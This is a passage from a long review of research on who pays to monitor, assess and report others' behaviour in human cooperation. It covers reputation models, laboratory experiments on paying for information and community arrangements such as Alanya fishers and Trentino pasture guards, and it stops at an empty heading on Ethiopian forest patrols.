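Under the new rule, evading discriminators and unconditional cooperators still help payers but get no help themselves. Anyone who doesn't pay the fee does best by not helping either, so the condition compares payers with defectors. The fee can now be almost as large as the net benefit of cooperation.

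Sasaki and colleagues also calculated where a population ends up from each starting mixture of the four strategies. With these values and simple standing, about 61.5 per cent of starting mixtures lead to a population of only payers. The rest lead to a population of defectors and some evading discriminators, in which nobody helps anybody. The 61.5 per cent would be the probability of success only if every starting mixture were equally likely, which is doubtful for real groups.

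Payers have difficulty spreading among defectors. A lone payer loses 0.3 per round, and payers earn more than defectors only once they make up about 61 per cent of the population. Evading discriminators make it easier for payers to spread because they recognise and help them. By the same equations, a rare payer in a population of defectors and evaders earns more than either group if evaders make up more than about 20 per cent. This result assumes that one player's fee is enough to keep the whole reputation system running.

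The remedy also depends on knowing who has paid. Sasaki and colleagues compare the fee to an automatic utility payment, where collecting the money also produces a list of who has paid. Their main analysis assumes that the list is always correct and costs nothing extra to keep. If payers had to cover that cost, it would be added to *k*, and in the example they could afford up to 0.19 more each. A supplement to the paper allows for mistakes in the list. With the example's other values, its equations imply that payers can resist invasion until about 23 per cent of the entries are wrong.

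Nobody therefore has to volunteer to check whether the neighbours have paid. However, the model leaves out what the person who runs the account might gain by selling places on the list.

### Payers who help non-payers

Another threat comes from players who pay the fee but help anyone in good standing, whether or not that person has paid. Sasaki and colleagues call them nonlinking discriminators and leave a full analysis to later work. When everybody pays, nonlinking players behave exactly like the other payers, so they can become more common through neutral drift, as cooperators do among peer punishers. Evaders can then get help from them, and with the example's values, evading becomes more profitable than paying once nonlinking players exceed about 80 per cent of the population.

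Mistakes in the first stage might prevent this drift. If the list sometimes shows a payer as a non-payer, ordinary payers save *c* by refusing to help that person, and nonlinking players do not. Sasaki and colleagues report preliminary results in which such mistakes gave ordinary payers the advantage.

Inaba and Takahashi (2019), in *Linkage Based on the Kandori Norm Successfully Sustains Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, studied the same weakness in more detail with a version of Panchanathan and Boyd's two-stage model. Each of 100 players could first give up 5 to produce a benefit of 10 for the rest of the group. They then played 20 rounds of a donation game in which a player could give up 1 to provide another with a benefit of 2. Besides Shunners, who refuse to help non-contributors, the model included Cooperating-Reciprocators, who also contributed but judged others only by their conduct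 in the donation game.

If nobody made mistakes in the first stage, Cooperating-Reciprocators spread by drift, and players who did not contribute could then invade. When players made mistakes in both stages and misread 5 per cent of one another's acts, the result depended on the assessment rule. Under Panchanathan and Boyd's rule, a slightly stricter form of simple standing, Cooperating-Reciprocators could invade. Simple standing kept them out when they were the only newcomers, but failed to prevent invasion in several runs where non-contributors could also appear. Stern judging, which economists also call kandori, prevented invasion in every run.

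Stern judging works better because it gives a player a bad reputation for helping a non-contributor, so Shunners stop helping that player at once. Under the more lenient rules, a Cooperating-Reciprocator loses good standing only after refusing to help a Shunner. This suggests that a prepaid reputation system would also be safer with stern judging. However, when people form their own opinions, disagreements spread easily under stern judging, and 20 rounds may have been too few for these disagreements to do much damage. Inaba and Takahashi also gave every player free information about who had contributed.

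### Helping people who will report

A central fee is less useful when only the two people in an exchange know what happened. In the model by Santos and colleagues, the recipient can pay to report what the donor did, and everyone then uses the same assessment rule to update the donor's reputation. If the recipient stays silent, the others are equally likely to assume that the donor helped or refused.

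Cooperation failed when Suzuki and Kimura let recipients report. Santos and colleagues add the assumption that donors can anticipate which recipients will report. A donor can meet four kinds of recipient, since each is either good or bad and either reports or stays silent. A strategy specifies whether to help each kind and, as a recipient, whether to report after being helped or refused. These five yes-or-no choices produce 2⁵ = 32 strategies.

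The population has 50 players, who tend to copy others with higher earnings. The benefit of help is 5, its cost is 1, and a report costs 0.1 or 0.2. Most kinds of mistake occur 1 per cent of the time.

In the most successful populations, players reported every act and helped only good recipients whom they expected to report. Donors had no reason to help silent recipients, because nobody would hear about the help. A player who stopped reporting saved 0.1 but lost almost all the help that reporters received. Second-order free riders therefore did worse than reporters, for much the same reason as in Hilbe and Traulsen's model, where donors helped recipients who were known to punish refusals.

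Santos and colleagues tested all 16 rules that judge a donor by the act and the recipient's reputation. Stern judging produced the most cooperation, followed by simple standing. One other rule matched simple standing, but it is the same rule with the labels "good" and "bad" swapped. Image scoring never produced more than 20 per cent cooperation, and the remaining rules did little or no better. Only stern judging and simple standing approve of helping good recipients and of refusing to help bad ones, while condemning those who refuse to help good ones.

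Under stern judging, some cooperation survived even when reporting cost 20 per cent as much as helping and donors misjudged who would report in about 10 per cent of cases. Higher reporting costs or more frequent errors reduced cooperation further. That reporting cost is 4 per cent of the benefit of being helped, whereas in Suzuki and Kimura's simulations cooperation failed to evolve at a cost of 1 per cent.

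Once reporting is common, players have a strong incentive to keep doing it. Even when 10 per cent of anticipations are wrong, a good player who stays silent loses about 4 units of help to save the 0.2 cost of reporting. That cost probably matters more at the start, because the first reporter among silent defectors bears it and gets nothing back. Wrong anticipations do damage at any stage, because a donor who mistakes a good reporter for a silent recipient will refuse to help, and the recipient will report the refusal.

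These errors can also cause reporting to decline. When nearly everyone reports, a donor who expects silence is often mistaken, so it is slightly safer to help all good recipients, including those who seem unlikely to report. Santos and colleagues found that selection favoured only this change in a population of reporters, and only weakly. If it spreads, silent players get as much help as reporters, and nobody has a reason to report.

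Donors in this model pay nothing to find out who will report. Santos and colleagues suggest that online platforms could show each user's past reviews, and the platform would then bear the cost of identifying people who never write any. They leave false reports to future work, along with players who seem willing to report but then do not. If players could bluff like this, someone would have to compare their reviews with the exchanges they took part in.

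The same incentive may apply to gossip. *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, a simulation study by Xinyue Pan and colleagues, argues that people cooperate with gossips to protect their own reputations, so gossips become more common and keep the reputation system going. This explanation likewise requires people to know who gossips.

### Leaving difficult cases unjudged

Judging how someone treated a person with a bad reputation takes particular effort, because a refusal to help may have been justified. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposed a rule called Staying, under which nobody judges these acts and the donor's reputation stays as it was. If the recipient has a good reputation, helping gives the donor a good reputation and refusing gives the donor a bad one.

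The main advantage of Staying is that it makes cooperation much easier to start. Suppose the reputation system assigns the wrong reputation with probability *e*₂, and let *λ* = (1 − *e*)(1 − 2*e*₂). In a population of defectors, discriminators who use Staying begin to earn more than the defectors when their share exceeds

*e*₂*c*/[*λ*(*b* − *c*)].

Under image scoring, simple standing or stern judging, they need a share of

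*c*/(*λb*).

If *b* is 1.5, *c* is 1, and each kind of error occurs 1 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 2 per cent under Staying and at least two thirds under the other rules.

The difference comes from how each rule treats players who meet a defector. Under simple standing and stern judging, a defector who refuses to help another defector gets a good reputation, and discriminators then waste help on that player. Under image scoring, discriminators lose their own good reputations by refusing to help defectors. Under staying, defectors who meet each other remain bad and discriminators who refuse them remain good, so the few discriminators can find and help one another.

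Sasaki and colleagues show this advantage in a model where assessment is free. In their discussion, they suggest that Staying would also reduce the cost of assessment and so ease the second-order free-rider problem, but they do not calculate or test the saving.

Staying would probably save observers little in a cooperative population. Suppose they pay *k* to assess an act towards a good recipient and nothing when the recipient is bad. With the error rates above, 98 per cent of players in a population of discriminators are in good standing, so Staying would cut the average cost by only about 2 per cent. If four fifths of the population were defectors, it would cut the cost by about 80 per cent. The rule therefore saves more while cooperation is getting started than it does once evaders have a cooperative population to exploit.

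Simple standing already saves observers some effort. It approves of donors who meet a bad recipient whether they help or refuse, so an observer doesn't need to know which they did, though the system still has to record the donor as good. Sasaki and colleagues also mention strict standing, which produces the same reputations as Staying but requires observers to watch every act. Staying would therefore be just as stable if it saved no effort, because its stability depends on the reputations it produces.

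The rule does not identify people who do not pay for assessment, so discriminators who pay still earn less than those who evade payment. The difference is the remaining cost of assessment. Unconditional cooperators also remain a threat because they have equally good reputations under Staying. In the example, they would earn more than paying discriminators if assessment cost more than about 0.02 per round.

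Staying can also work when people keep their own private opinions of others. In *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, Staying was one of four rules that sustained cooperation in this setting when the benefit of help was 1.5 times its cost.

Some evidence suggests that people withhold judgement in this way. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments in which a total of 600 people in Japan rated somebody who had either helped or refused to help a person with a good or bad reputation. In one scenario, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker is either always willing to cover for others or often takes time off for selfish reasons. In another, a neighbour asks for personal advice, and the third is a donation game. The table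 gives the median ratings, on a scale from 3 to 15 with a midpoint of 9.

| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The median rating for refusing a bad recipient was neutral in every scenario, and ratings clustered around the middle rather than splitting into approval and disapproval. But participants gave people credit for helping a bad recipient, which the Staying rule does not do. If a neutral rating means that the donor's reputation stays the same, the participants' judgements match another of the four rules that sustain cooperation with private opinions.

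Yamamoto and colleagues could not tell whether participants were withholding judgement or did not know what to think. Participants were also given all the information, so the experiments do not show that people stay neutral to save effort.

### Observing only some actions

Observers could also save effort by ignoring some acts at random. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, found that this need not weaken cooperation. In their model, others observe an act with probability *q*, and if they miss it, the donor keeps the same reputation.

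The reason is simplest to see under a rule such as simple standing, where a new reputation does not depend on the old one. If observers see every act, a donor who refuses to help a good recipient gets a bad reputation for one round and loses help worth *b*. If they see only a share *q* of acts, they are less likely to notice the refusal, but a bad reputation then lasts 1/*q* rounds on average. The expected loss is

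*q* × *b*/*q* = *b*,

so helping good recipients is still worthwhile whenever *b* exceeds *c*. With a benefit of 3 and one act in ten observed, a refusal has a 10 per cent chance of costing the donor 30 instead of a certainty of costing 3. Kim and Murase prove that the same cancellation occurs under rules that also consider the donor's previous reputation.

The result holds only if people play for a long time. In the earlier example, where a generation lasted only ten rounds, a defector could expect to earn more than discriminators when observers assessed 9 per cent of acts. Kim and Murase also point out that people in bad standing may stop cooperating if they are unlikely to be reassessed before they leave.

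Missing an act is much less harmful than losing a reputation. Kim and Murase also modelled "reputation fading", in which people know a recipient's reputation only with probability *f* and otherwise treat the recipient as unknown. Stable cooperation then requires players to help unknown recipients, so refusing to help others reduces a player's future help only when people know that player's reputation. The condition becomes

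*fb* > *c*.

With a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 1, people must know more than two thirds of reputations. If they punish bad recipients instead of refusing to help them, with a fine of 2 that costs the punisher 0.5, they need to know only about 29 per cent. Everyone cooperates in these populations, so people rarely bear the cost of punishing. A group that wants to save on assessment is therefore better off keeping its records and updating them less often, rather than letting them disappear.

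Kim and Murase do not include a cost of observation, so the saving is again an inference, but it is more substantial than for Staying. If each assessment costs *k* and players assess only a fraction *q* of acts, the average cost per round falls to *qk*. In the earlier example with simple standing, assessment cost those who paid for it 0.03 per round but saved them only about 0.0098, so they earned less than unconditional cooperators. If they assess one act in ten, the cost falls to 0.003 and they earn more than unconditional cooperators.

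Evading discriminators still have an advantage of 0.003 over payers, so the payers' share would still fall from 90 to 10 per cent, but over about 1,460 units of time instead of 146. Kim and Murase treat *q* as fixed, whereas in Suzuki and Kimura's model it depends on how many people are willing to assess others. Cooperation can survive a very low *q* if people play for long enough, but not once nobody assesses anyone.

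Observing fewer acts also causes more trouble when opinions are private, because people who see different acts come to disagree about one another. Kim and Murase cite earlier work showing that if only one person observes each act, no assessment rule that everyone follows can keep cooperation evolutionarily stable.

People who deal repeatedly with the same partner can check less often without creating a free-rider problem, because whoever stops checking saves the cost but also bears the risk that the partner will cheat. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as this reduced monitoring, in games where players may have to pay to monitor a partner's actions.

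Prepayment and partial observation could work together among strangers. In Sasaki and colleagues' prepaid system, assessing one act in ten would reduce the fee from 0.3 to 0.03 if the whole cost came from assessing individual acts. Payers would then earn more than defectors once they made up about 6 per cent of a population otherwise made up of defectors, instead of 61 per cent. None of the studies described here tested this combination. The full saving is unlikely in practice because the system would still have to record every player's payment in every round, and that cost does not fall when observers watch fewer acts.

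## Experiments on paying to learn what others did

Theorists have used models of costly assessment to study whether people who pay to judge others can survive among people who don't. Experimenters have mostly studied the simpler question of how many people will pay at all. In most experiments on punishment, players see everyone's contributions for free, so they can leave only the punishing to others. A smaller number of experiments also charge players for this information.

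### Buying a clearer view

People sometimes punish on very poor evidence. In a 2010 experiment by Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni, players often saw incorrect figures for one another's contributions and had no way to check them. They punished one another anyway, and much of the punishment fell on the wrong people. In *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?* (working paper 2019, journal version 2021), Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni let players pay for better information before punishing.

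The experiment used 240 people in Hamburg, mostly undergraduates, in 60 fixed groups of four. They played a public goods game for 20 periods. Each player received 22 units per period and could contribute up to 20, and each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member of the group. Before contributing, players decided how accurately they would see the others' contributions. Those who paid nothing had a 50 per cent chance of seeing each true figure, and otherwise saw a random number. One payment raised the chance to 75 per cent and two raised it to 100 per cent. After seeing the contributions, players could spend 1 unit to deduct 3 from another player.

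Each payment was 0.2 units in half of the groups and 1 unit in the other half. Nicklisch and colleagues also varied whether players learned, before contributing, who had paid for information.

| Price per payment | Who had paid was | Average payments, from 0 to 2 | Average contribution | Average spent on punishment | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | private | 1.04 | 14.73 | 1.01 | 39% |
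| 0.2 | public | 1.18 | 15.30 | 0.76 | 49% |
| 1 | private | 0.62 | 12.72 | 1.50 | 9% |
| 1 | public | 0.47 | 9.35 | 0.76 | 17% |

In the last column, 0 is what players earn if they all keep their units, and 100 per cent is what they earn if they all contribute 20. Both figures assume that nobody monitors or punishes.

Almost every player made either two payments or none, so half the average number of payments is roughly the share of players who monitored. Raising the price fivefold cut this share by about half overall, from 52 to 31 per cent when monitoring was private and from 59 to 24 per cent when it was public.

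Players showed little interest in partial information, which suggests why they monitored. A player might want to make one selfish group member contribute everything as cheaply as possible. Better information saves this player money because fewer fines are imposed by mistake and smaller ones are enough to deter defection. By Nicklisch and colleagues' formula, the first payment for information saves about 1.4 units of punishment and the second only about 0.7, so at a price of 1 the player should make one payment and stop. A player who dislikes punishing the wrong person has no such reason to stop halfway, because each payment removes the same amount of error. Players' all-or-nothing choices fit this second motive better.

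Only 14 per cent of players who had not monitored punished anybody in a given period, compared with 45 per cent of those who had. Even after monitoring, some players unfairly punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had, especially when information was expensive.

### Monitoring as a third-order public good

Nicklisch and colleagues call monitoring a third-order public good, although most authors class it with punishment as a second-order one. Contributions provide the public good itself, punishment protects contributions, and monitoring makes punishment accurate enough to work. People can free-ride on others in all three.

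In this experiment, players who did not pay to monitor could not see what the monitors saw, so they shared only the benefit of deterrence. Within a group, players who monitored more tended to earn less than the others, because they paid for the information and then did most of the punishing. But groups that monitored more did better. A group in which everyone monitored fully achieved about 44 percentage points more of the possible gain than a group in which nobody did. This does not prove that monitoring caused the difference, because groups chose how much to monitor and more cooperative people may have monitored more.

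The random assignment of prices gives firmer evidence. The higher price caused groups to achieve about 31 percentage points less of the possible gain. Higher spending on information accounts for only about 3 of those points, and lower contributions and heavier punishment account for the rest.

Public monitoring also served as a warning. Players contributed about 1.4 units more for each additional payment for monitoring that the rest of their group had made on average. This gave people a reason to monitor publicly, but overall they monitored no more in public than in private. Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that some players may have relied on the monitoring they expected from others. At the high price, others may have avoided monitoring because it would have committed them to paying to punish as well.

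In the groups with public monitoring, players who monitored received less punishment than others who had contributed the same amount. The estimates imply that full monitoring spared a player about 0.9 units in fines, more than its cost of 0.4 at the low price but less than its cost of 2 at the high price. This looks like the punishment of second-order free riders that other experiments have had trouble finding. But high contributors monitored more, so players who could not see contributions clearly might instead have taken monitoring as a sign of contributing.

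### Seven ways to organise enforcement

Groups can also require everyone to pay for monitoring, or leave punishment to an authority. *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment* (Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà, 2023) varied both arrangements in the same experiment. The analysis covers 932 people who played online in groups of four for five rounds. Each player received 10 tokens per round to contribute or keep, and each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member. Players also held a deposit of 6 tokens, which they could lose if they contributed fewer than 8 tokens and monitoring caught them. In groups with monitoring, each offender had a two-thirds chance of being caught.

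Goeschl and colleagues combined voluntary and compulsory monitoring with three kinds of punishment, making six versions of the experiment. Each player could choose whether to pay 1 token to see the results when monitoring was voluntary, and everyone had to pay when it was compulsory. Under self-punishment, offenders chose whether to give up their deposit. Under peer punishment, each informed player could take 2 tokens from an offender at no cost. Under delegated punishment, the computer took all 6 tokens from every offender who was caught, if at least one player had paid for monitoring. The seventh version, the baseline, had self-punishment and no monitoring.

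| Monitoring | Punishment | Average contribution | Average earnings | Earnings less the monitoring token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | self | 6.57 | 19.48 | 19.48 |
| Voluntary | self | 6.79 | 20.21 | 19.21 |
| Voluntary | peer | 6.95 | 19.91 | 18.91 |
| Voluntary | delegated | 7.92 | 20.44 | 19.44 |
| Compulsory | self | 6.51 | 19.58 | 18.58 |
| Compulsory | peer | 7.24 | 19.71 | 18.71 |
| Compulsory | delegated | 7.81 | 19.82 | 18.82 |

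Delegated punishment produced the highest contributions because it was the most reliable. An offender could expect to lose 4 tokens as long as one person in the group had paid. Peers used only about 47 per cent of the punishment available to them, although it was free, so an offender whose whole group was informed could expect to lose about 1.9. Neither loss is large enough to deter a player from contributing nothing, since contributing the threshold of 8 tokens costs 4.8. But a player who would have contributed 6 anyway gives up only another 1.2 to reach the threshold. Average contributions under delegated punishment were very close to 8.

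When monitoring was compulsory, peer punishment clearly raised contributions above the baseline, by 0.67 tokens. This increase was worth about 0.4 tokens to each player, but larger losses of deposits cancelled almost half of that gain. The remaining 0.23 tokens could easily be due to chance. With voluntary monitoring, the difference in contributions from the baseline could also be due to chance.

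Even these earnings understate what monitoring cost. Players in the six versions with monitoring received an extra token each round to pay for it, which they could keep if monitoring was voluntary. The reported averages imply that players in the baseline did not get this token, so the last column of the table subtracts it from the earnings in the other versions. After this subtraction, delegated punishment with voluntary monitoring only matches the baseline, and every other version falls below it. Goeschl and colleagues reported significantly higher earnings than in the baseline for both kinds of delegated punishment and for self-punishment with voluntary monitoring, but the extra token is large enough to account for all three differences.

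It does not affect comparisons among the six versions with monitoring, since all of those players received it. Among these versions, how punishment was organised made no significant difference to earnings. Players contributed about as much when monitoring was voluntary as when it was compulsory, but earned about half a token more, roughly what they saved by not always paying for monitoring.

In the voluntary versions, players paid less often when somebody else's payment would do. They paid 50 per cent of the time under delegated punishment, where one payer was enough for the whole group, and 64 per cent of the time under peer punishment, where only those who paid could punish. This reliance on others did little damage in groups of four. If players decided independently, all four would fail to pay in only about 6 per cent of rounds under delegated punishment.

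Under self-punishment, players still paid 46 per cent of the time for information they could not use against anyone. Some of the demand for monitoring may therefore come from curiosity, or from players being willing to spend a token that the experimenters gave them for that purpose.

### Choosing who watches

In *Peers or police?*, DeAngelo and Gee (2020) compared monitoring by peers, such as a neighbour who reports illegal dumping, with monitoring by the group, such as a police patrol. When the experimenters imposed the monitoring, both kinds led to similar provision of the public good. When players had to choose it, peer monitoring did about as well as when it was imposed, but groups failed to set up group monitoring, and provision of the public good was 44 per cent lower.

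Goeschl and colleagues report that group monitoring in this experiment needed nearly unanimous support. The voting rule may have caused much of the failure, because a few players could block monitoring that the others would have paid for. Players have been more willing to pay for an enforcer in other experiments. In *Gun For Hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2011), players paid for delegated punishment more than 70 per cent of the time, and it raised welfare by 15 to 40 per cent. DeAngelo and Gee conclude that peer monitoring may be the safer choice when nobody knows how willing a group is to monitor.

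### Punishing without finding out

In the experiments so far, groups met repeatedly, so players could gain later from making others contribute now. Goeschl and Jarke (2013), in *Non-Strategic Punishment when Monitoring is Costly*, removed that motive. In their experiment, 134 students in Heidelberg played a game in which two people each kept 10 tokens or gave them to the other, who received 30. Each player then received 40 tokens and could spend some on punishment, where each token spent took 3 from the person punished. Everyone played once as a possible victim, able to punish their own partner, and once as an outsider, able to punish somebody from another pair.

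Players set their punishments in advance. A player who wanted the punishment to depend on what the other person had done paid a fee of 0, 5 or 10 tokens, which varied by session. A player who punished the person regardless paid no fee.

| Role | Fee | Paid to know and punished | Punished without knowing | Did not punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0 | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| Partner | 5 | 21% | 12% | 67% |
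| Partner | 10 | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| Outsider | 0 | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Outsider | 5 | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| Outsider | 10 | 17% | 26% | 57% |

Most people stopped punishing once they had to pay to find out whom to punish. But a minority punished blindly, and among outsiders, who had not themselves been cheated, blind punishers outnumbered those who paid to find out. This matters because large communities depend on outsiders to enforce norms. Blind punishment costs the punisher as much as any other kind, but it gives nobody a reason to cooperate because it falls equally on cooperators and defectors.

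Defecting gained a player 10 tokens. When information was free, partners took 21 tokens more from defectors than from cooperators, so defection was unprofitable. The difference fell to 6.5 tokens with a fee of 5 and to 4.6 with a fee of 10, so either fee made defection profitable. When information was free, outsiders took 18 tokens from someone who had cheated a cooperator, but they took only about 8 when there was a fee.

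Players did not realise that the deterrent had largely gone. They expected defection to cost them 12.3 tokens more than cooperation when the fee was lower and 10 tokens more when it was higher, and they cooperated about as often as when information was free. They played each game only once, so they had no chance to learn otherwise.

The fees were much larger than in Hamburg, where full information cost at most 2 units out of 22. Hamburg players who did not pay could also still see contributions, though unreliably. Both differences may help explain why blind punishment was more of a problem in Heidelberg. Goeschl and Jarke suggest that blind punishers might mind letting a cheat escape more than hurting a cooperator, but they did not test this.

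### Checking why somebody refused to help

Simple standing and stern judging work only if observers know whom a donor refused to help. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people look for this information and whether they will pay for it.

The experiment had 160 participants in groups of 10, who played for 100 rounds. In each round, donors could pay 200 points to give a recipient 250. They always saw the recipient's last three decisions, in random order. In 12 groups, they could also pick one of these decisions and see what the recipient had known about the other person at the time. This was free in six of those groups and cost 5 points in the other six. The four control groups did not have the option.

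Judging by the numbers of decisions in the analysis, donors checked the background to a decision a little over half the time when checking was free, but about one time in nine when it cost 5 points, just 2 per cent of the benefit of being helped.

Donors mainly checked refusals, which made up 62.5 per cent of the free checks and 87.5 per cent of the paid ones. They were also more likely to check when a recipient had a mixed record. When donors learned that a recipient had refused to help somebody who rarely helped, they usually helped the recipient, but they were much less likely to do so if the recipient had refused a helpful person. Finding out whom a recipient had helped made less difference. People therefore seem to check when the information is most useful under simple standing, which treats all help as good.

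Participants differed greatly in how they decided whether to help. The largest group considered only whether the recipient had helped others. They helped 4 per cent of recipients who had refused three times and 81 per cent of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority also considered the reasons for a refusal. A few helped mainly to maintain their own reputation, and their rate of helping fell from 60 to 15 per cent once they had recently helped twice.

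Donors helped in 60 per cent of decisions when checking was free, 51 per cent when it cost 5 points and 48 per cent in the control groups. With so few groups, these differences could be due to chance. But helping declined over the 100 rounds when checking was costly or impossible, whereas with free checking it held steady until near the end.

Nobody could see whether a donor had paid to check, so a donor who skipped the payment kept 5 points and lost no reputation, much like an evading discriminator. The experiment also made the problem easier than it usually is in the models, because the computer recorded every decision for free and donors paid the 5 points only for the context.

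### Ignoring information that costs nothing

Reading information takes attention even when it is free. In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018), 152 people played a similar helping game in which they could open up to four of ten pieces of information about each recipient. Five showed whether the recipient had helped in each of the previous five rounds. The other five showed, for each of those rounds, how often the person the recipient met had helped others before then.

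Players opened two pieces of each kind of information in 38 per cent of decisions. In 20 per cent they looked at four of the recipient's own actions and nothing else, and in 14 per cent they opened nothing. They used the information differently depending on what they saw first.

If players first saw that the recipient had helped someone, that person's record made no detectable difference to their decision. If they first saw that the recipient had refused someone, they were less willing to help when the person refused had a record of helping. Donors in Swakman and colleagues' experiment treated refusals the same way.

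Some players first looked at the other person's record. If it was good, they rewarded recipients who had helped that person. If it was bad, they were less likely to look at what the recipient had done, and what they saw had no significant effect on their decision. Okada and colleagues point out that this fits Staying, the rule under which nobody judges how a donor treats someone with a bad reputation.

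The support for Staying is limited, however, because it comes from only 254 of the 6,232 decisions that Okada and colleagues analysed, too few to rule out a small effect. When players saw a refusal first, they did judge how the recipient had treated people with bad reputations. Whether people save effort in the way Staying assumes may therefore depend on which information they see first.

### Reporting what a partner did

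Participants in Kamei and Nesterov (2024), *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, had to create information, whereas Swakman and colleagues' participants paid to use it. They played a prisoner's dilemma with randomly changing partners and could report what each partner had done. Reporting was a public good, since a report helped only the partner's future partners. When reporting was free, most participants reported and they cooperated successfully. When it was costly, they were much less likely to report and did not achieve strong cooperation.

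*Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, a 2020 working paper on the experiment, shows that cooperation also depends on how a group stores reports. Strong cooperation did not develop when a costly report went only to the partner's next partner. When all future partners could read the reports, people still reported only occasionally, but the reports gradually accumulated and cooperation grew. This fits Kim and Murase's model, in which losing records does more harm than rarely updating them.

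Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, found that letting people see their partners' past behaviour for free may not increase cooperation by itself, and estimated that some players always defect. Paying for assessment is worthwhile only if enough people act on what they learn.

### Can short games show whether assessment lasts?

These experiments contradict the simplest prediction from self-interest, that nobody will pay for information that mainly benefits others. They are less informative about the evolutionary models, which predict that even if some people start paying to assess others, assessors will disappear because people copy those who earn more. Players in Hamburg learned only their own earnings and the punishment they had received, so those who monitored could not see that others in their group were earning more by not monitoring.

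Monitoring still declined there. The average number of payments fell from 0.96 in the first ten periods to 0.70 in the last ten, a drop of 27 per cent, while punishment fell by half. Models of assessment predict that monitoring will fall less than punishment, since assessors have to keep watching even when people cooperate. Twenty periods are too few to tell whether monitoring would have settled at a lower level or disappeared. It also rose again in the final period, perhaps because players expected others to defect at the end.

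Goeschl and colleagues' online experiment lasted only five rounds, so it is even weaker evidence about whether people would keep paying for information. If they paid partly out of curiosity, their interest might fade once they knew what their group was like. In the Heidelberg experiment, players cooperated because they overestimated the deterrent, and in a longer game they could have discovered their mistake.

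The sums were small too. Full information in Hamburg cost the equivalent of 1.2 or 6 euro cents per period, and checking a decision in Swakman and colleagues' experiment cost less than 2 cents. People might be less willing to give up an evening to watch a canal. But people in a real community also have reasons to keep checking on others that students playing anonymously for an hour mostly lack. The stakes are larger, and community members can talk to one another, remember who kept watch and expect to meet for years.

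A better test would show players what monitors and non-monitors earn, then replace the players one by one with newcomers who could copy either group. Baum and Richerson's experiment with successive generations did something similar for punishment, but none of the experiments on costly information described here did so for monitoring.

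## Who monitors in real communities and markets

Participants in those experiments had to pay a fee to see what others had done. Outside the laboratory, the effort needed to monitor others depends largely on what people are already doing. A group can often arrange its rules so that the people best placed to see an offence also have a reason to act on it.

### Watching while working

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which have managed them for centuries. In the arrangements that lasted, the monitors were users of the resource or answered to its users.

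Monitoring takes the least effort when people do it in the course of using the resource. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers draw lots for fishing spots and move along by one spot each day, so that everyone gets a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn it is to use a good spot will be there early in the morning, so anyone who takes it out of turn will meet the one person who would lose a day's catch by not objecting. The other fishers also benefit from the objection, but the objector's own gain is enough to make it worthwhile.

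Rules can also make it easy to judge whether someone has broken them. In Törbel, a Swiss village, households cut timber together on an agreed date, pile it into equal stacks and draw lots for them. Anyone who cuts a tree at another time is breaking the rule, so a witness doesn't need to know how much wood that household has already taken.

Where users cannot easily see one another, communities have appointed monitors and rewarded them in various ways. The first three rows of the table come from Ostrom's cases and the last from northern Italy.

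| Community | Who watches | What the monitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alanya fishery | the fisher whose turn it is | a good spot for the day |
| Törbel pastures | a village official | half of each fine |
| Japanese village forests | hired detectives, or the village men in rotation | wages, or cash and saké from offenders |
| Trentino pastures | guards, and members who report offences | a third of each fine for the guards, and a similar reward for members |

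Rotation removes the advantage of leaving the work to others because everyone takes an equal turn, though watching is still not profitable. It also makes shirkers easy to identify even when nobody steals any wood, as paying into a punishment fund in advance does.

Ostrom adds that monitors learn how closely others are following the rules, which matters to people who will comply only if most others do. *Governing the Commons* also describes fisheries and irrigation schemes that failed, but a collection of cases cannot show how often communities succeed when they try one of these arrangements.

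### Guards who live on fines

Villages in Trentino wrote charters for their common pastures, a system that ran from about 1200 until Napoleon abolished it around 1800. The economist Marco Casari studied the charters of more than 200 villages. *Reciprocity* (Guala 2012) uses these charters as an example of how communities avoid the cost of punishment. Offenders' fines paid for enforcement, so members did not have to volunteer for it. Smaller villages and those in remote valleys were less likely to adopt a charter, presumably because neighbours there could watch each other well enough without one.

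If the threat of a fine deters everybody, however, guards paid out of fines earn nothing and have no reason to keep watching. Suppose a guard gives up 2 units of income from other work for each day on the pasture and keeps 4 units of each 12-unit fine. The guard must then catch at least one offender every two days to break even. In Trentino, guards collected most fines from outsiders who trespassed, and these fines may have kept the job worthwhile even if the villagers were obeying the rules.

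Guards who profit from fines may also punish for the money. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) found that paying third parties to punish led the people they punished to contribute less to others. Alam and Rai argue that this happens because the person punished can no longer tell whether the punisher cares about the norm. Groups did not notice the problem and offered rewards for severe punishment, which reduced their own welfare. The Trentino charters limited this danger by having a local court, not the guards, settle disputes among members. The guards could impose fines but not physical punishment.

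Someone still had to draw up the charter and persuade the village to adopt it. Guala points out that Ostrom's work on the second-order problem deals mainly with this cost of setting up an institution, whereas most models of punishment deal with the continuing cost of imposing sanctions.

### Forest patrols in Ethiopia

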